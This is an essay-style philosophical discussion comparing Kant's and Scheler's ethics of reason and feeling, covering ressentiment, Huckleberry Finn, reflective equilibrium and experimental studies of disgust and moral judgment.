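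Husserl's division of labour is clearer than Kant's, but his supreme principle seems to require someone to break a promise if doing so would bring about a slightly better result. Murphy stresses that Kant recognises no duty to produce the best overall consequences. A Kantian can say that a person's worth limits what anyone may do for the sake of a better result, and that Husserl's principle does not capture those limits.

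### Distrust of what people are given

Scheler argued that Kant relied on reason because he had inherited from Hume and Thomas Hobbes a false picture of what people have before they reason. Hume had broken experience up into separate impressions, and Hobbes had described human beings as creatures of restless appetite who compete for power and safety. According to Scheler, this picture required something to impose order, so Kant supplied an understanding to organise the impressions and a practical reason to govern the appetites. Scheler concluded that without the picture, neither is needed.

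Scheler thought that desires have an order of their own, much as people hear a melody as a whole rather than assembling it from separate notes. On his view, what tempts a person already reflects what she values, so her reason does not have to discipline blind impulses. An honest accountant, for example, rarely has to resist an urge to embezzle, because she seldom feels one.

Scheler also thought that hostility and distrust toward the world and toward his own nature lay behind Kant's theory. He claimed that Kant saw both as a chaos that people have to master, and he contrasted this attitude with a loving trust in the world. This diagnosis of Kant's character is speculative, and it would not refute the theory even if it were correct.

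Kant's writing on inclinations only partly supports Scheler. In the *Groundwork* he says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them. But in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he insists that our natural inclinations are good, and that evil comes from freely putting them before the moral law. Murphy, following the Kant scholar Allen Wood, stresses how much Kant blamed this on rivalry between people. People need company but also want to feel superior to those around them, so they become envious, greedy and domineering. This competition resembles the kind Hobbes described, but Kant does not trace it to the body or the senses. He even describes greed as a passion that exaggerates the worth of money until a person can no longer compare it properly with anything else, which is close to Scheler's account of infatuation.

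A Kantian can also point out that desires may be orderly and still be wrong. A loyal member of a criminal gang might never dream of informing on his friends, just as the accountant never dreams of embezzling. The order itself still has to be evaluated, a task Kant gives to reason and Scheler to preferring. Scheler's criticism of Hume and Hobbes therefore removes one motive for Kant's theory but does not settle whether Kant or Scheler is right about this.

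Scheler is also partly open to the charge of imposing an order. He prided himself on describing what people experience and thought Kant had constructed it. But Wolfhart Henckmann, in his introduction to the collection he edited with Bermes, concedes that Scheler's own theory will strike a modern reader as abstract and constructed, especially its law that every kind of mental act has its own kind of object. This law makes it look inevitable that feeling has values as its objects, which is what Scheler needs to establish.

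### Duty in place of insight

Scheler thought that Kant's ethics puts the consciousness of duty where moral insight should be, and so encourages people to do what they ought to do without considering what good it does. An inner command can be blind, he argued, and people often appeal to duty in order to stop thinking. Suppose a man visits his elderly father every Sunday because he ought to, without ever considering what good the visits do. In Scheler's view, if the man came to see how much his father looks forward to Sundays, he would no longer need to tell himself that he had to go.

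Scheler revived Socrates's view that nobody who truly knows what is good fails to will it. He thought Socrates was wrong only in treating this knowledge as intellectual. A person may know intellectually that something is good and do nothing about it, but if she felt its value fully, she would will it.

This is a poor description of what Kant recommends, though it may fit people who follow rules that others have drilled into them. Kant requires a person to examine her principle and ask whether she is respecting the people it affects. He also held that applying rules takes judgment. Murphy explains that Kant regarded moral judgment as a skill acquired through practice, and that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he added difficult questions to his discussions of particular duties to help readers develop it. A Kantian son would have to consider whether his father wants a visit, a phone call or help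 with the garden.

The revived Socratic claim is also hard to believe. A drinker may feel very clearly what he is doing to his family and still open another bottle. Scheler could reply that the drinker doesn't feel it *fully*, but if he says this about every failure, no failure could count against the claim. Even the son who understands what his visits mean will sometimes be tired on a rainy Sunday, and the thought that he ought to go may then help him. So Scheler's good case against duty without understanding doesn't extend to duty in general.

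### Why a value should bind anyone

The more serious Kantian objection to insight is that it cannot explain obligation. Scheler held that what is good ought to exist. He called this an *ideal* ought, and thought that it becomes a demand on people when we relate it to a will that might go against it. But even if a garden on a piece of waste ground would be good, it doesn't follow that Ruth has to dig it. Someone who asks why she must do something is asking about her own will, and Korsgaard complains that philosophers who answer by pointing to a value have refused to take the question seriously. A Kantian says that the moral law binds Ruth because it is the principle by which she governs herself. Anything from outside, including a value, could move her only if she already cared about it.

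In *An Examination of Max Scheler's Phenomenological Ethics*, Wigmore (2015) maintains that a theory like Scheler's can deal with problems of this kind better than forms of intuitionism that rely on reason. He thinks that feeling and striving reveal values directly, and can therefore supply both moral knowledge and the motive to act on it. This would explain why someone who feels the cruelty of a joke is usually moved to object. But being moved to act differs from being obliged to act, since people can feel strongly moved to do something they have no duty to do, or feel no motive to do their duty.

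The appeal to self-government also faces difficulties. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on it, resists the temptation to be soft, and despises himself when he fails. If binding oneself creates an obligation, he seems obliged to carry out his murders. Korsgaard accepts that his obligations are in a sense real, but argues that he would give up the code if he reflected further, because it conflicts with the value of humanity. Her reply again depends on the disputed argument about humanity.

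Forlè and Songhorian (2013), in *The Place of Values in a World of Norms*, summarise Virginia Sanchini's view that Kant and Scheler are not really incompatible here, because they have different ideas of what a foundation for ethics is. Kant offered an account of what gives moral demands their authority, while Scheler was mainly concerned with what first shows people what is good.

Sanchini's suggestion removes some of the conflict but not all of it. If a child falls into a pond in front of Ruth, the danger to the child seems enough to oblige her to help, without any thought about the principles by which she governs herself. Scheler's approach fits this case better than Kant's. The garden is different because no one is in danger and anyone could plant it. Scheler therefore needs to explain which values oblige which people, and a ranking of values is not enough to do that.

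### How anyone can tell that a will is good

Kant doubted that anyone could be certain of having acted purely from duty even once, since hidden self-interest might have played a part. According to Scheler, this leaves Kant with only a negative sign of a good will, namely that the person acted against her inclinations. Kant would then have no way of recognising the goodness of a shopkeeper who enjoys being honest. Scheler thought that we can be aware of such goodness directly, as we are of other values. He added that a person should not aim at her own goodness, which appears "on the back" of an act meant to bring about some other good. He thought that a man who helps a neighbour in order to be good is behaving like a Pharisee.

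Scheler confuses what makes a will good with how an observer can tell that it is good. For Kant, a person's will is good when they act on the moral law because it is the law. Acting against inclination is only evidence of this, and Kant was right not to expect certainty about whether someone's will is good. People often deceive themselves about their motives. A fraudster may also seem kinder than an honest man, so even if observers can be directly aware of someone's goodness, they can easily be fooled into thinking they are.

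Still, Scheler was right to distrust sacrifice as a sign of a good will. Fanatics sacrifice their comfort and sometimes their lives, but this doesn't make their wills good. Kant himself sometimes recognised goodness without seeing a struggle. He wrote that his mind bowed before a plain, upright man. He explained this as respect for the law, but it is the kind of experience Scheler meant.

### What one person alone is called to do

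On Kant's view, if it is right for Ruth to do something, it must be right for anyone in the same position. Scheler thought this holds only for a minimum of morality, beyond which each person has her own vocation. For the gifted nurse in the office job, that would mean going back to the ward.

Scheler also objected to Kant's idea of autonomy. He argued that reason is the same in everyone, so a law that comes from a person's reason is not distinctively hers. He called this rule by reason "logonomy" and considered it an extreme form of subjection for the person. He regarded a person as the source of all her acts of loving, preferring, thinking and willing, and thought that she is autonomous when she sees for herself what is good and wills it for herself.

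Peter Winch gave a strong example in a 1965 essay on Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Captain Vere must decide whether to hang a sailor who has unintentionally killed an officer and whom Vere believes to be innocent before God. Vere condemns the sailor because military law requires it. Winch thought that he himself could not have done so, but concluded that each of them would have found out what was right for him. If Winch is correct, two people can face the same choice and rightly make opposite decisions.

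A Kantian will ask how Vere differs from someone who would be wrong to condemn Billy. If Vere has sworn an oath or knows that his crew is close to mutiny, his principle can include that fact, and anyone with the same oath and crew ought to decide as he did. If there is no difference, it is mysterious how only one of them could be right to condemn Billy. Kant also leaves more room for individuals than Scheler suggests. As Murphy explains, the duty to help others is a *wide* duty, which requires people to adopt an end but not to perform any particular action. The nurse may choose whom to help and which of her talents to develop. Korsgaard goes further and derives obligations from the roles people identify with, such as being someone's mother or a member of a profession.

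But Kant's wide duties explain only why the nurse *may* go back to the ward, while Scheler wanted to explain her sense that she *must*. Husserl accepted a similar objection to his own ethics from his colleague Moritz Geiger, who said it would be ridiculous to ask a mother to work out whether caring for her child is the best thing she could achieve. In his later manuscripts, Husserl wrote that love can make an absolute demand on one person that no comparison of values would yield.

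The mother's case is convincing, though a Kantian can say that any mother in her place would have the same duty. A calling that no one else could share is more doubtful. Bernard Williams imagined the painter Paul Gauguin leaving his family to paint in Tahiti, and this Gauguin would probably have said he had to do it. Scheler need not approve, because he did not think a calling cancels the ordinary duties people owe one another. But a person who feels strongly called is badly placed to judge whether she is neglecting those duties, and asking whether she would accept the same conduct from others is a useful check.

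Murphy thinks neither theory can both guide people's decisions and explain why they hold such different ideals. Kant's principle can readily give an answer in the deposit example. Scheler says more about why a nurse, a captain and a painter might honestly see different things as required of them, but he offers them less help in deciding what to do.

### Did Scheler only reverse the ranking?

Blosser (2010) argues in *Can a Schelerian ethic be grounded in the heart* that Scheler kept the division between reason and feeling that he set out to overcome. Western philosophers since Plato have mostly thought that reason brings order and that feeling tends towards disorder. Scheler rejected this view, but according to Blosser he still held that reason gives access to logic and emotion to values. Since values are what count in ethics, this placed feeling above reason, which Blosser regards as the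 romantic belief that emotion is inherently superior.

Scheler's own words support the charge that he gave reason no part in discovering values. He wrote that reason is as blind to values as "ears and hearing are blind to colors", which leaves it only the task of working out how to achieve what is valuable. The charge that he was a "romantic" is weaker, because he did not trust feelings merely because they were strong, and he thought that people's hearts are often disordered.

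In a passage that Murphy quotes, Wood says that Kant's critics project onto him an "erroneous stereotype" of reason and feeling as opposites. Wood can point to Kant's duty to cultivate sympathy and to the feelings, such as respect and love of human beings, that Kant thought a moral person must have. But on Kant's theory none of these feelings determines what is right. Wood's defence therefore shows that Kant valued feeling, but not that he thought anyone could learn moral principles from it.

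Husserl's position avoids both extremes. According to Forlè and Songhorian, Veniero Venier reads Husserl as holding that people feel a value but truly understand it only when they make a rational choice. This matches how people often correct their feelings. If Ruth found out that her colleague had asked the manager to read the report in that voice as a joke, her indignation would probably fade. She would have changed her view by learning a fact and drawing a conclusion from it, but she might also need to hear the reading differently before it stopped seeming cruel.

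## How could anyone tell a true feeling from a false one?

A new fact could correct Ruth's indignation. She might learn, for example, that the colleague had asked for the mocking voice. But suppose she and the manager agree on all the facts. He knows he humiliated the colleague, and he thinks a little humiliation toughens people up. Ruth feels that the reading was cruel, while he feels that it was funny and bracing. If feelings disclose values, at least one of them is deceived, but how could either find out?

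Someone who thinks a stick in water is bent can run a finger along it or hold it against a ruler. Critics of Scheler ask what could check a feeling in this way. If Ruth checks her indignation against another feeling, such as a friend's or her own the next morning, that feeling needs checking too. If she checks it against a judgment, such as that the manager was using his colleague merely as a means, the judgment settles the matter. Her feeling only prompted her to make it, a conclusion that a Kantian would accept but Scheler could not.

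Sight has a similar problem, since people read rulers with their eyes. The philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show the senses to be reliable without relying on them at some point. Still, touch and sight work differently and go wrong for different reasons, so it would be a strange coincidence if both were mistaken about the same stick. A useful check doesn't have to be infallible, but it must be able to give a different result from the thing it checks. Scheler's followers need a check like this for feelings.

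### Deception and error

Scheler distinguished deception, in which something appears that isn't there, from error, in which someone draws the wrong conclusion from what they see. Vandervort Brettler (1970), in *The Function of Wertfühlen in Scheler's Theory of Value*, illustrates deception with a man who hallucinates a banquet. (*Wertfühlen* is Scheler's word for feeling a value.) The man may describe the colours and smells of the dishes accurately, but he will still go hungry. Someone who takes a wax figure for a living person is in error, though she may see every detail of the figure correctly.

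In the same way, Ruth would be in error if she felt the cruelty of one reading and concluded that the manager was always cruel. She would be deceived if the reading felt cruel to her only because she disliked him. Better reasoning wouldn't remove the deception, since she could reason well from what appeared to her. Scheler thought she would have to go back to the thing itself and feel it afresh.

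Scheler held that a feeling is free of deception when its object is *self-given*, meaning that it is present "in person" and is exactly as the person takes it to be. He considered it absurd to ask for a further criterion. People need signs only when they don't have the thing itself in view, as when a jeweller looks for a hallmark because she can't tell by looking whether a ring is gold. Scheler complained that anyone who begins by demanding criteria wants to stand outside experience like a judge. Mohr (2014) emphasises in *Max Scheler's Critical Theory* that for Scheler, arguments and definitions only point to what a person has to see for herself. A phenomenologist therefore "talks less, is silent more, and sees more".

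Scheler is right that we must be able to recognise some things without a criterion, since otherwise we would need a further criterion to recognise each one. But he also admitted that people sometimes believe they have grasped a value when they have not, and they may be as certain as someone who has. Telling them that a value is self-given when it is truly present helps neither person, because both believe that it is present.

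Vandervort Brettler makes this her main criticism. Scheler advised people to set aside their preferences, upbringing and period in history, and then look again. If two people did this and still disagreed, he did not think either had to doubt their own insight, because such insights are hard to communicate. He also thought some values are accessible only to one person or one culture. Vandervort Brettler considers whether people could detect illusions by comparing their insights, but finds that these two claims give such comparisons only a secondary role. She concludes that Scheler has not excluded illusion and that, unless someone improves on his account, his theory may be merely a collection of "untrustworthy, though occasionally brilliant, insights".

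She also finds a source of illusion that Scheler missed. In her view, people feel the value of a thing as it appears to them, and how it appears depends on what they attend to and what they expect. Ruth could therefore go wrong by missing the colleague's wink, or by feeling the wrong value in a scene she had observed correctly. Ordinary questions, such as whether the colleague winked, can correct many false feelings, but they won't settle Ruth's disagreement with the manager, who noticed everything she noticed.

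### Different peoples, one order

Disagreements between cultures seem to make the problem worse. In *Formalism*, Scheler replied that most of these disagreements are not about values. Peoples differ in their customs, in how well they live up to their own standards, in their ethical theories, and in what they count as marriage, theft or murder. He argued, for example, that people who sacrificed human beings to their gods did not approve of murder, because they didn't think of the sacrifice as destroying the victim. Values themselves are at issue only when peoples differ in *ethos*, his term for the values a people can feel and the order in which it prefers them.

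Scheler thought that even these differences reflect partial views of a single order. A warrior people may feel the value of courage intensely and hardly notice the value of patient craftsmanship, while a people of craftsmen does the reverse. Both are right about what they feel, and a visitor who lived with each could learn to appreciate both values. On this view, moral change can be discovery, as when people come to feel that mocking the disabled is cruel and so notice something their grandparents missed.

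Scheler's theory of partial views is a good answer to anyone who infers from the variety of moral codes that there are no objective values. It works less well when feelings conflict. Many slave-owners felt that it was fitting for slaves to be humble, and many slaves felt that such humility was degrading. Nobody can combine these feelings into a fuller view, so Scheler must say that some of these people were deceived, and he needs a way to tell which. His treatment of human sacrifice shows how easily the theory can lead someone to judge a practice too generously. It relies on how the people performing the sacrifice understood it, though the victim may have understood it differently.

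### Ressentiment

Scheler did explain in detail one way feelings become systematically false. His *Ressentiment* (1915) describes a "self-poisoning of the mind" that begins when people repress envy, hatred and the desire for revenge. He took the French word from Nietzsche, who had claimed in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) that powerless people once took imaginary revenge on their masters by inventing a morality that condemned them.

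Rodríguez Duplá (2019), in *Max Scheler y los trastornos del ordo amoris*, explains how ressentiment distorts a person's feeling of value. She clearly feels the value of something other people have, such as health, beauty or intelligence, but believes that she can never have it herself. Her frustration builds up because she can't do anything about it, and she eventually finds relief by ceasing to feel that the thing is valuable. The fox in the fable says the grapes he can't reach are sour, but he still thinks sweet grapes are worth having. A fox with ressentiment would come to despise sweetness. Rodríguez Duplá regards this as a form of pride, because the person will acknowledge a value only if she possesses it.

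Suppose a violinist fails three auditions for an orchestra and then begins to find orchestral music pompous. The music really does sound pompous to her now, so she isn't lying to save face, but her sincerity doesn't protect her from being wrong. Asking her to listen again, as Scheler would, may not help either, because the rejections will still affect how she hears it.

But a friend might notice that her taste changed in the month of the third rejection, although the orchestra was playing as it always had. If the violinist sees from this that she would probably have come to feel contempt whether or not the music was pompous, she has a reason to distrust her contempt that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of orchestral music. This is the kind of check that seemed to be missing, though it shows only that her contempt is poor evidence about the music, not that the music is good.

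The same limit applies to Scheler's use of the idea. Nietzsche had traced Christian love to ressentiment. Scheler defended Christian love but blamed ressentiment for modern humanitarianism, and thought ressentiment had become an important force in the social movements of his time. Some campaigners for equality may well have been envious, but envious people can make just demands. If farm labourers demand higher wages, whether their demand is just depends on such things as their work, their pay and what the landowner can afford. A diagnosis of ressentiment is also convenient for the people who are resented. The mocking manager, for example, could use it to dismiss any complaint from his colleague.

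Scheler's cure for a disordered heart was repentance, the subject of an essay he wrote in 1917. As Rodríguez Duplá explains, Scheler denied that repentance is a futile wish to undo the past. A person's past actions continue to open some possibilities for her and close others, and by repenting she can change their power over her. This may describe how people recover from false feelings, but a person has to suspect that she was wrong before she can repent.

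### Scheler's enthusiasm for war

Scheler's own feelings during the First World War are a hard test of his theory. In the second half of 1915 he wrote "The War as Total Experience", an essay that Hans Bernhard Schmid examines in a chapter of Cusinato and Bruttomesso's collection. Scheler had used two parents mourning their child to illustrate his idea of feeling something together, and in the essay he applied this idea to the whole of Germany. He claimed that Germans everywhere were hoping, fearing and suffering as one, and shared a "rock-hard belief in victory". He thought this experience was greater than the sum of what individual Germans felt.

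He wrote that this had become "as plain as the sun" and that everyone who took part in the experience knew it immediately. He compared the unity of Germany to a forgotten star that someone finds again through a telescope. Just as the star does not depend on the telescope, he thought, what Germans had found did not depend on whether they won the war.

Few people were better prepared than Scheler to avoid this mistake, since he had published his distinctions between shared feeling, contagion and identification two years earlier. Yet according to Schmid, he reclassified the enthusiasm as identification only after the war, in the revised edition of *The Nature of Sympathy*. If his later view is correct, then in 1915 he had mistaken a loss of self for an insight, and it had seemed self-given to him.

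Schmid doubts that Scheler merely applied a sound concept to the wrong case. He thinks concepts such as "community" always carry views about how people ought to live together. Scheler wanted Germany to be a true community, not a collection of individuals, which he saw as the English idea of society. He described the feelings of millions of very different people as though Germany were already such a community. Schmid doesn't conclude that people never share emotions, but he advises anyone who uses such concepts to study the political hopes that have shaped them.

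One failure does not refute a method. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell was sure he saw canals on Mars, and astronomers did not give up telescopes when he turned out to be wrong. But they could check his claim with better telescopes, which showed no canals, whereas Scheler had declared in advance that even defeat would have no bearing on what he saw. Kantian training did little to prevent such mistakes either, since Hermann Cohen and Paul Natorp, two of the leading Kantians in Germany, also wrote in support of the German cause.

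### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Kant's remedy for unreliable feeling is to test one's conduct by a principle. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses two people whose principles were worse than their sympathies. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people treated slaves as property, and he has never thought to question this. His conscience bothers him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says the man is white.

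Bennett describes this as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) points out that he also saw such a victory as a triumph of irrationality over reason. Jim's fear and trust are good reasons not to betray him, so that view seems too harsh if Arpaly is right that people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as moral reasons. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) likewise defends Huck against James Montmarquet, who argued that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim.

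The case is less favourable to Scheler than it first appears, because Huck feels both sympathy for Jim and guilt about helping him. Afterwards he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Twain wrote that Huck had "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience", but Huck can't tell from the feelings themselves which is sound. Readers can tell because they already know that slavery is wrong. By a "bad morality" Bennett means one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he admits that he can't prove his own to be better.

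Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and directed the murder of millions of Jews, is Bennett's example of someone who put principle above sympathy. In a speech to SS officers in October 1943, Himmler complained that every German supported exterminating the Jews but wanted to spare the one decent Jew he knew. He praised his men for remaining decent, as he saw it, while standing among hundreds of corpses. He regarded pity as a weakness they had to overcome to do their duty to the German people. Yet a German's feeling for the one Jew he knew well, which Himmler was teaching people to ignore, was better evidence about Jews than anything in Nazi doctrine.

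A Kantian will correctly say that neither of these principles has anything to do with the moral law, which forbids treating people merely as means. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, said at his 1961 trial that he had tried to live by Kant's principle, and he stated it roughly accurately. But he admitted that he had stopped following it once he was carrying out the genocide.

But Scheler can say just as truly that correct feeling condemns slavery and genocide. Both men have to explain how a person can know that her feeling is correct or that she has applied the law correctly. If Huck asked whether everyone could return runaway property to its owner, he would find no fault with the principle. He can't learn from the universal-law test that Jim is not property. He has to recognise Jim as a person, which he does by travelling with him, listening to his plans to buy his wife out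 of slavery, and coming to care about him. A Kantian can reply that anyone could infer from these plans that Jim is a rational being, but many slave-owners heard similar plans and did not draw that conclusion.

People should not always side with sympathy. Bennett himself says it can conflict with good moralities as well as bad ones. A father who can't bear to hear his daughter cry may put off a vaccination she needs. He ought instead to follow the principle that her health matters more than a moment's distress.

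### How much a second feeling adds

If feelings are fallible evidence, we can ask how strong that evidence is. Suppose Ruth feels indignant in 80% of cases where someone has done wrong and in 30% of cases where the person is innocent, and the two kinds of case are equally common. In 100 cases of each kind, she will be indignant at 80 wrongdoers and 30 innocent people. So when she is indignant, the probability that the person has done wrong is 80 out of 110, or about 73%.

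Suppose that Omar, who is just as reliable as Ruth, was also in the room and formed his own impression before talking to anyone. He will share Ruth's indignation in 64 of the 80 real wrongs (80%) and 9 of the 30 innocent cases (30%).

| What happens | Real wrongs (of 100) | Innocent cases (of 100) | Probability of a wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is indignant | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Ruth and Omar are indignant independently | 64 | 9 | 88% |
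| Ruth is indignant and Omar always catches it from her | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Ruth is indignant but Omar, judging independently, is not | 16 | 21 | 43% |

If Omar merely caught the feeling from Ruth, which Scheler called contagion, he would be indignant whenever she was, so his indignation would add nothing to her evidence. The last row also matters, because an independent observer can strengthen Ruth's evidence only if he could also have weakened it.

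This partly answers the objection that one feeling can't check another, because it can when the two are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when their feelings are likely to go wrong for the same reason. If ten people in Huck's town were indignant at him for helping Jim, treating their feelings as independent would put the probability that he had done wrong above 99.99%. But they all learned from the same families, churches and newspapers that slaves were property, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one person's reaction. The same applies to the shared certainty that impressed Scheler in 1915.

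The calculation uses invented rates of 80% and 30%. To measure the real ones, someone would have to sort many cases into wrongs and innocent acts, then see how often Ruth was indignant in each group. If he sorted them by his own indignation, he would measure only how far Ruth agreed with him. If he sorted them by Kant's principle, he would assume that the principle was right and he had applied it correctly. He could measure how often people become indignant because they misunderstood what happened, since he can establish the facts separately. But he has no similar way to measure how often people who know all the facts feel the wrong value.

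### Adjusting feelings and principles to each other

If neither feelings nor principles can serve as the final test, people can still use each to correct the other. John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with moral judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she has less reason to trust, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

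Huck could have done this on the raft. He believes that people should return property, that Jim is property, and that a person must keep his promises. He also feels sympathy for Jim and guilt about Jim's owner. But he has made promises to Jim, and nobody can owe a promise to property. If he gave up the belief that Jim is property, he could keep his other principles, and his sympathy would make sense. He could also explain his guilt as something he learned from people who profited from slavery. Sympathy alone would not have led him to this conclusion, but without it he would have had no reason to start questioning what he had learned.

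Rawls advised people to set aside judgments they make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Scheler would object that this could exclude the experiences in which people become aware of values. The reading upset Ruth, and if it was cruel, she was right to be upset. It would be better to discount a feeling because there is a specific reason to think it misleading, as there is with the violinist's contempt, than because it is strong.

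The philosopher Richard Brandt pressed a more serious objection, that a set of beliefs can be coherent and false. If someone's starting points have no credibility, making them consistent won't give them any. Bennett's third example, the American theologian Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758), shows how this could happen. Edwards believed that God justly torments the damned for ever, and that the saints in heaven will watch without pity. As far as we can tell, his feelings agreed with his principles, so he had no conflict to resolve.

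Coherence within one person's mind is therefore not enough. Ruth also needs to hear from people whose feelings come from different experiences, especially those whom her principles affect. She could ask the colleague how the reading felt to him, and ask the manager whether he would want the same treatment from his own boss. The manager might admit that he hated it when he was a junior and has since talked himself out of minding, which would be a reason to distrust his amusement. Or he might say, consistently and sincerely, that he would welcome it. Ruth could not then prove him wrong, but she would know much better than before how far his feelings and her own depend on who they are and what they have been through.

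## What experiments show about emotion in moral judgment

The manager might tell Ruth that the reading seemed cruel to her only because she was already in a bad mood. Psychologists can test claims like this by putting people in a bad mood and seeing whether they condemn more, or by studying people with blunted emotions and seeing whether they condemn less. The results bear on whether emotion causes moral judgments and whether people could make them without it.

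Experiments cannot by themselves show that emotion discloses values. Suppose a drug suppressed indignation, and everyone who took it stopped finding mockery cruel. Scheler would say the drug had blinded them to the cruelty, while Hume would say it had removed the sentiment that makes people call mockery cruel. Both explanations fit the result, so testing more people would not show which is right.

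### Four accounts of how people judge

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually judge first and reason afterwards. Someone who hears about a case of incest feels a flash of revulsion and immediately judges that it is wrong. If anyone asks her why, she looks for reasons to defend that judgment, as a lawyer would to defend a client. If Haidt is right, changing what people feel should change their judgments, and refuting their reasons should make little difference.

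The neuroscientist Joshua Greene thinks that a fast emotional process competes with a slower, calculating one. He relies on stories about a runaway train that will kill five workmen. Most people approve of pulling a lever to send the train down a siding, where it will kill one man. Far fewer approve of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the train, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Greene thinks the idea of pushing someone to his death arouses a strong emotion, which usually overrides the calculation. If so, people who feel less emotion should be more likely to approve of pushing.

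In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that people reach moral judgments mainly by inference, though the inference is often quick and unconscious. On his account, they start from beliefs about who got hurt, who meant to do it and who had agreed to what. Emotions can direct their attention to such things but seldom change a verdict on their own. If May is right, irrelevant feelings should have little effect on moral judgments, while beliefs about harm and intention should have a large one.

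The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 2014 that affect is a learning system, in which a person's feelings adjust to how earlier situations turned out. She may therefore feel uneasy about a plan before she can say what is wrong with it. Railton expects people with damaged emotions to learn badly from experience, and he expects that intuitions people can't justify will often be sound.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

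Disgust seemed to offer the clearest test of Haidt's view because people can feel it without blaming anyone, as they do at a rotten egg, whereas anger usually involves the belief that someone has done wrong. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a trigger word, either "take" or "often". Participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained their trigger word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported harsher judgments from people near a foul-smelling spray. They also found this effect with a filthy desk and a disgusting film clip, but only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

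The largest effect came from a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, who holds that wrongness depends on a person's sentiments. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six acts, including shoplifting and bribe-taking. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than the others did, by more than one standard deviation, which is a very large difference for a psychological experiment.

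These results did not hold up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 51 studies (20 of them unpublished) with a total of 5,102 participants. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers tended to publish experiments that found an effect. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimate to −0.01.

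Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues then repeated the drink experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, 2020). On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, but it didn't make them judge more harshly than people who had drunk the sweet punch.

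A recent experiment suggests otherwise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same six stories on three occasions, with an open bottle in front of them that smelled of fish, strawberries or nothing. The students condemned harm to people and animals more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one, but their judgments of impure acts, such as drinking urine, did not change. Haidt's later work would predict the reverse, since he ties disgust to purity in particular, though *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes that psychologists still disagree about that connection. Among 93 children aged three to six, the smell affected only the judgments of those aged four to five. Because the effect appeared in only one kind of story and one age group, and the samples were small, it is weak evidence against the much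 larger replication.

Disgust at the act itself might still matter. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more severely, with a correlation of 0.23. But Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgments, both moral and non-moral. People who are easily disgusted may simply react strongly to most things.

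Experiments that separate disgust from harm favour May. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) reports a study in which about 200 people read about someone attending a crowded festival while sick. The researchers varied how harmful and how disgusting the illness sounded. Harm accounted for 34% of the variation in how far participants treated attending as a moral matter, while disgust accounted for almost none. In an earlier study by Edward Royzman and colleagues, people judged a guest who spat into a napkin at a dinner party. Whether they thought he had affected anyone badly predicted their verdicts better than how disgusting they found him.

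This evidence counts against the view that any unpleasant feeling easily turns into moral condemnation, an idea Scheler never held. Nausea from a herbal drink is a feeling-state and isn't about shoplifting, so he would not expect it to reveal that shoplifting is wrong. The failed replications help anyone who trusts feelings, because if a nasty taste could regularly make innocent people seem guilty, Ruth would always have a reason to doubt her indignation.

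### Julie and Mark

Haidt's other main evidence comes from an experiment that he and two colleagues never formally published. As *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes it, students at the University of Virginia heard stories about cannibalism, incest, and a man who could save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The researchers also invited them to drink juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls. Haidt expected the students to reason about the theft, but to feel strongly that the other acts were wrong without being able to say why.

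In the famous incest story, the siblings Julie and Mark sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. When they mention birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that neither occurred. Many eventually say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, a reaction Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

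In 2015 Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the story in three studies. Many participants did not believe the story's claim that Julie and Mark came to no harm, so they did have a reason to condemn the siblings. Others appealed to a moral rule against incest, which the interviewer had not counted as a reason. Once the researchers counted both kinds of reason, hardly anyone fitted Haidt's description. Railton adds that an act can be wrong because of its risks, and he compares the siblings' night together to a game of Russian roulette in which nobody happens to die.

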